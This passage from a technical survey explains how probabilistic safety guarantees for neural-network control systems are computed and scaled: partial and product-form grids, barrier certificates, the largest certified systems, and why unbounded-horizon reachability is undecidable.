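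A one-step bound of 0.5 would be of little use over a long run, because if it held at each of ten steps, the guarantee for all ten would be about 0.001. These experiments show that bound propagation can handle many more variables than the grid can, but they don't provide certificates for high-dimensional trajectories.

### Leaving some variables out of the grid

The cost grows exponentially only with the number of variables that the verifier divides into intervals. Wicker and colleagues therefore left out variables they considered irrelevant to safety, such as the direction of a robot's main sensor.

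Leaving a variable out is equivalent to giving it one interval that covers its whole range. The recursion stays sound if the verifier propagates that whole range through the policy and the model, and either proves that the variable is still in the range at the next step or counts the probability of leaving as failure.

For example, suppose a proof assumes a battery charge between 20% and 100%, and each step uses 10 percentage points. A robot that starts fully charged leaves this range at the ninth step. If the verifier has checked the one-step bounds only within this range, it cannot chain them over ten steps.

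A partial grid can be sound and still certify nothing outside the goal. Suppose the verifier divides only the positions of the point mass and lets each velocity lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.1. Along one axis, the position interval $[1.00, 1.02]$ leads to $[0.825, 1.055]$, which contains the original interval. The same happens along the other axis and for every other cell. Each cell outside the goal is therefore in its own landing set, so its certified value stays 0. Dividing each velocity into five intervals reduces the added width from 0.21 to 0.042, so the verifier can determine which way the mass is moving.

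Partial grids work best when the omitted variable has almost no effect on the others. A physically irrelevant variable can still affect the bounds if it is an input to the networks, because training can leave small weights on it. The verifier has to include the effect of those weights over the variable's whole range.

### Storing the probabilities one variable at a time

If the noise is independent across variables, the probability of landing in a cell is a product with one factor per variable. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that using this product can make interval models tighter and reduce the computation they require. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti use it for control in *Scalable Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems via Structural IMDP Abstractions* (2024).

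The verifier stores a probability range for each interval of each variable instead of one for every landing cell. For the point mass with 35, 35, 5 and 5 intervals, it stores 80 ranges per starting cell and action instead of 30,625. With twelve variables, it would store 240 instead of 29 trillion.

The product form also limits the adversary. Suppose each of two variables lands in the upper half of its range with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the system succeeds if both land in the same half. Each of the four combinations has a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. An ordinary interval model allows the adversary to give each successful combination only 0.16, so the certified probability of success is 0.32. If the probabilities must be products, the worst case is 0.4 for one variable and 0.6 for the other, which gives $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$.

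Finding the exact worst product can be hard with many variables. A simpler method handles one variable at a time and lets the adversary choose the second distribution after seeing the first variable's value. In the example, this gives 0.40, which is still sound and better than 0.32.

This approach saves memory, but the verifier still needs a value for each of the $m^n$ starting cells, and computing each value still involves all the landing cells with non-negligible probability. The product form also fails for a Bayesian network as a whole. If half the stored networks predict a move up and to the right and the other half predict one down and to the left, the two coordinates are not independent, even if their noise is independent. A verifier could use the product form for each stored network separately and average the results.

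If the dynamics themselves separate, the savings are much greater. For example, if a mass moves in six dimensions, each force depends only on the position and velocity along its own axis, and the task is only to stay inside a box, then the axes are independent and the probability of success is the product of six probabilities, one for each axis. The verifier can compute each on a grid of 175 cells, for a total of 1,050. An obstacle in the middle of the box removes this advantage because the safety of a position then depends on several axes at once. A learned network that takes all the variables as inputs usually couples the axes too.

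### One function instead of a grid

A barrier certificate replaces the table of cell values with a single function $B$. If $B$ meets the safety conditions given earlier and its expected value rises by at most $\beta$ per step, then

$$P(\text{safe for } N \text{ steps}) \;\ge\; 1 - \bigl(B_0 + \beta N\bigr),$$

where $B_0$ is the highest value of $B$ on the starting region. To certify 0.9 over 50 steps with $B_0 = 0.05$, for example, $\beta$ must be at most 0.001. The state that determines $\beta$ may be one that the system almost never visits.

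In Laurenti and Lahijanian's random-walk example, which has only one state variable and a true probability of 0.988, more flexible barriers improved the bound only up to a point. Polynomial barriers gave bounds of 0.001 at degree 2, 0.828 at degree 4, and 0.839 at both degrees 12 and 16. A neural network barrier with two hidden layers gave 0.802. The plateau suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from using the same $\beta$ everywhere.

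A polynomial needs more coefficients as the number of variables grows. At degree 4, it has 70 coefficients in four variables and 1,820 in twelve, which is far fewer than the number of cells in a grid. For a fixed degree this growth is polynomial, although Laurenti and Lahijanian describe it as exponential. It becomes exponential if the degree has to rise with the number of variables. For example, a polynomial of degree 12 in twelve variables has 2.7 million coefficients.

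Finding the best polynomial barrier $B$ is a convex problem for some systems with polynomial dynamics, but a neural network is not a polynomial. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala et al., 2022) therefore encloses the network between piecewise linear functions and searches for a barrier that works for every function between them. Tight linear bounds usually require dividing the state space, which brings back part of the computation a grid requires. The pieces can be larger than the recursion's cells because $B$ can vary within each piece. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that if $B$ is itself a neural network, the work of proving that it satisfies the barrier conditions also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

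The formula above also covers only safety. A system that never moves can satisfy it without reaching the goal, so a reach-avoid proof needs another condition that forces progress toward the goal.

### The largest certified systems

The table shows the largest tests with published details for the approaches described above, with one forward-set result for comparison.

| Approach | System | State variables | Steps |
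|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, complete grid (Wicker and colleagues) | Point mass | 4 | 50 |
| Bayesian network, one step only (Wicker and colleagues) | Extended point mass | 32 or 48 | 1 |
| Interval model of a network (Adams and colleagues) | Nonlinear system | 5 | No fixed limit |
| Landing sets, no network (Gracia and Lahijanian) | Four rooms | 4 | 15 |
| Forward sets, no probabilities (CORA) | Quadrotor | 12 | 5 seconds of continuous motion |

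The forward proof for the quadrotor covers only one starting region, while the grid methods cover a much larger set of starting states. Most of the grid computation may be unnecessary if only one starting region needs to be certified.

### Expensive or impossible

A certificate may still be possible when the computation needed grows exponentially. If the policy is a ReLU network, the equations of motion are linear and there is no noise, then a run with a fixed number of steps is itself one large ReLU network. If the safe set and the goal are also made of finitely many polytopes, a complete verifier can in principle decide in finite time whether every starting state meets the specification, though the calculation may take far too long to be practical.

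With known noise and smooth transition probabilities, Laurenti and Lahijanian's convergence theorem plays a similar role for safety, but its guarantee can require a very fine grid. If the transition probabilities change as quickly with the state as in the random walk, guaranteeing a total error below 0.1 over 50 steps requires cells of width 0.0005. For four variables, each with a range of length 1, that is 2,000 intervals per variable and $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ cells in total. Much coarser grids can be enough in practice.

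When the horizon has no limit, however, no algorithm can decide for every neural-network control system whether it ever reaches a target set. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this in 2024 in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. The result holds even when the equations of motion are very simple and the controller has fixed depth.

A counter machine is a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. These machines can run any program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

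Three state variables, the current line and the two counters, can describe the machine at any time. A small ReLU network can carry out one instruction. If a counter holds the whole number $c \ge 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - c)$ equals 1 when the counter is zero and 0 otherwise. Similar combinations identify the current line, and if $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ equals 1 only when both are 1. Feeding the network's output back as the next state runs the program. If the target set contains the states on the "stop" line, deciding whether the system ever reaches that set would also decide whether the program stops.

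For any fixed horizon, a verifier can run the machine for that many steps. The proof also relies on unbounded counters. It doesn't rule out proving a particular controller safe, and many systems have invariant sets that can be used to prove they stay safe forever.

Gaussian noise can make the unlimited-horizon problem easier. If the safe set is bounded, the noise has at least a fixed probability $p > 0$ of pushing the system out of it at each step, either into the goal or into failure. The probability that the outcome is undecided after $N$ steps is at most $(1-p)^N$, so the unlimited-horizon reach-avoid probability differs from the $N$-step probability by at most this amount. If $p = 0.01$, 459 steps bring the difference below 0.01. A verifier that can approximate the finite-horizon probability can therefore approximate the unlimited-horizon one, although the computation required still grows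 exponentially with the number of state variables.
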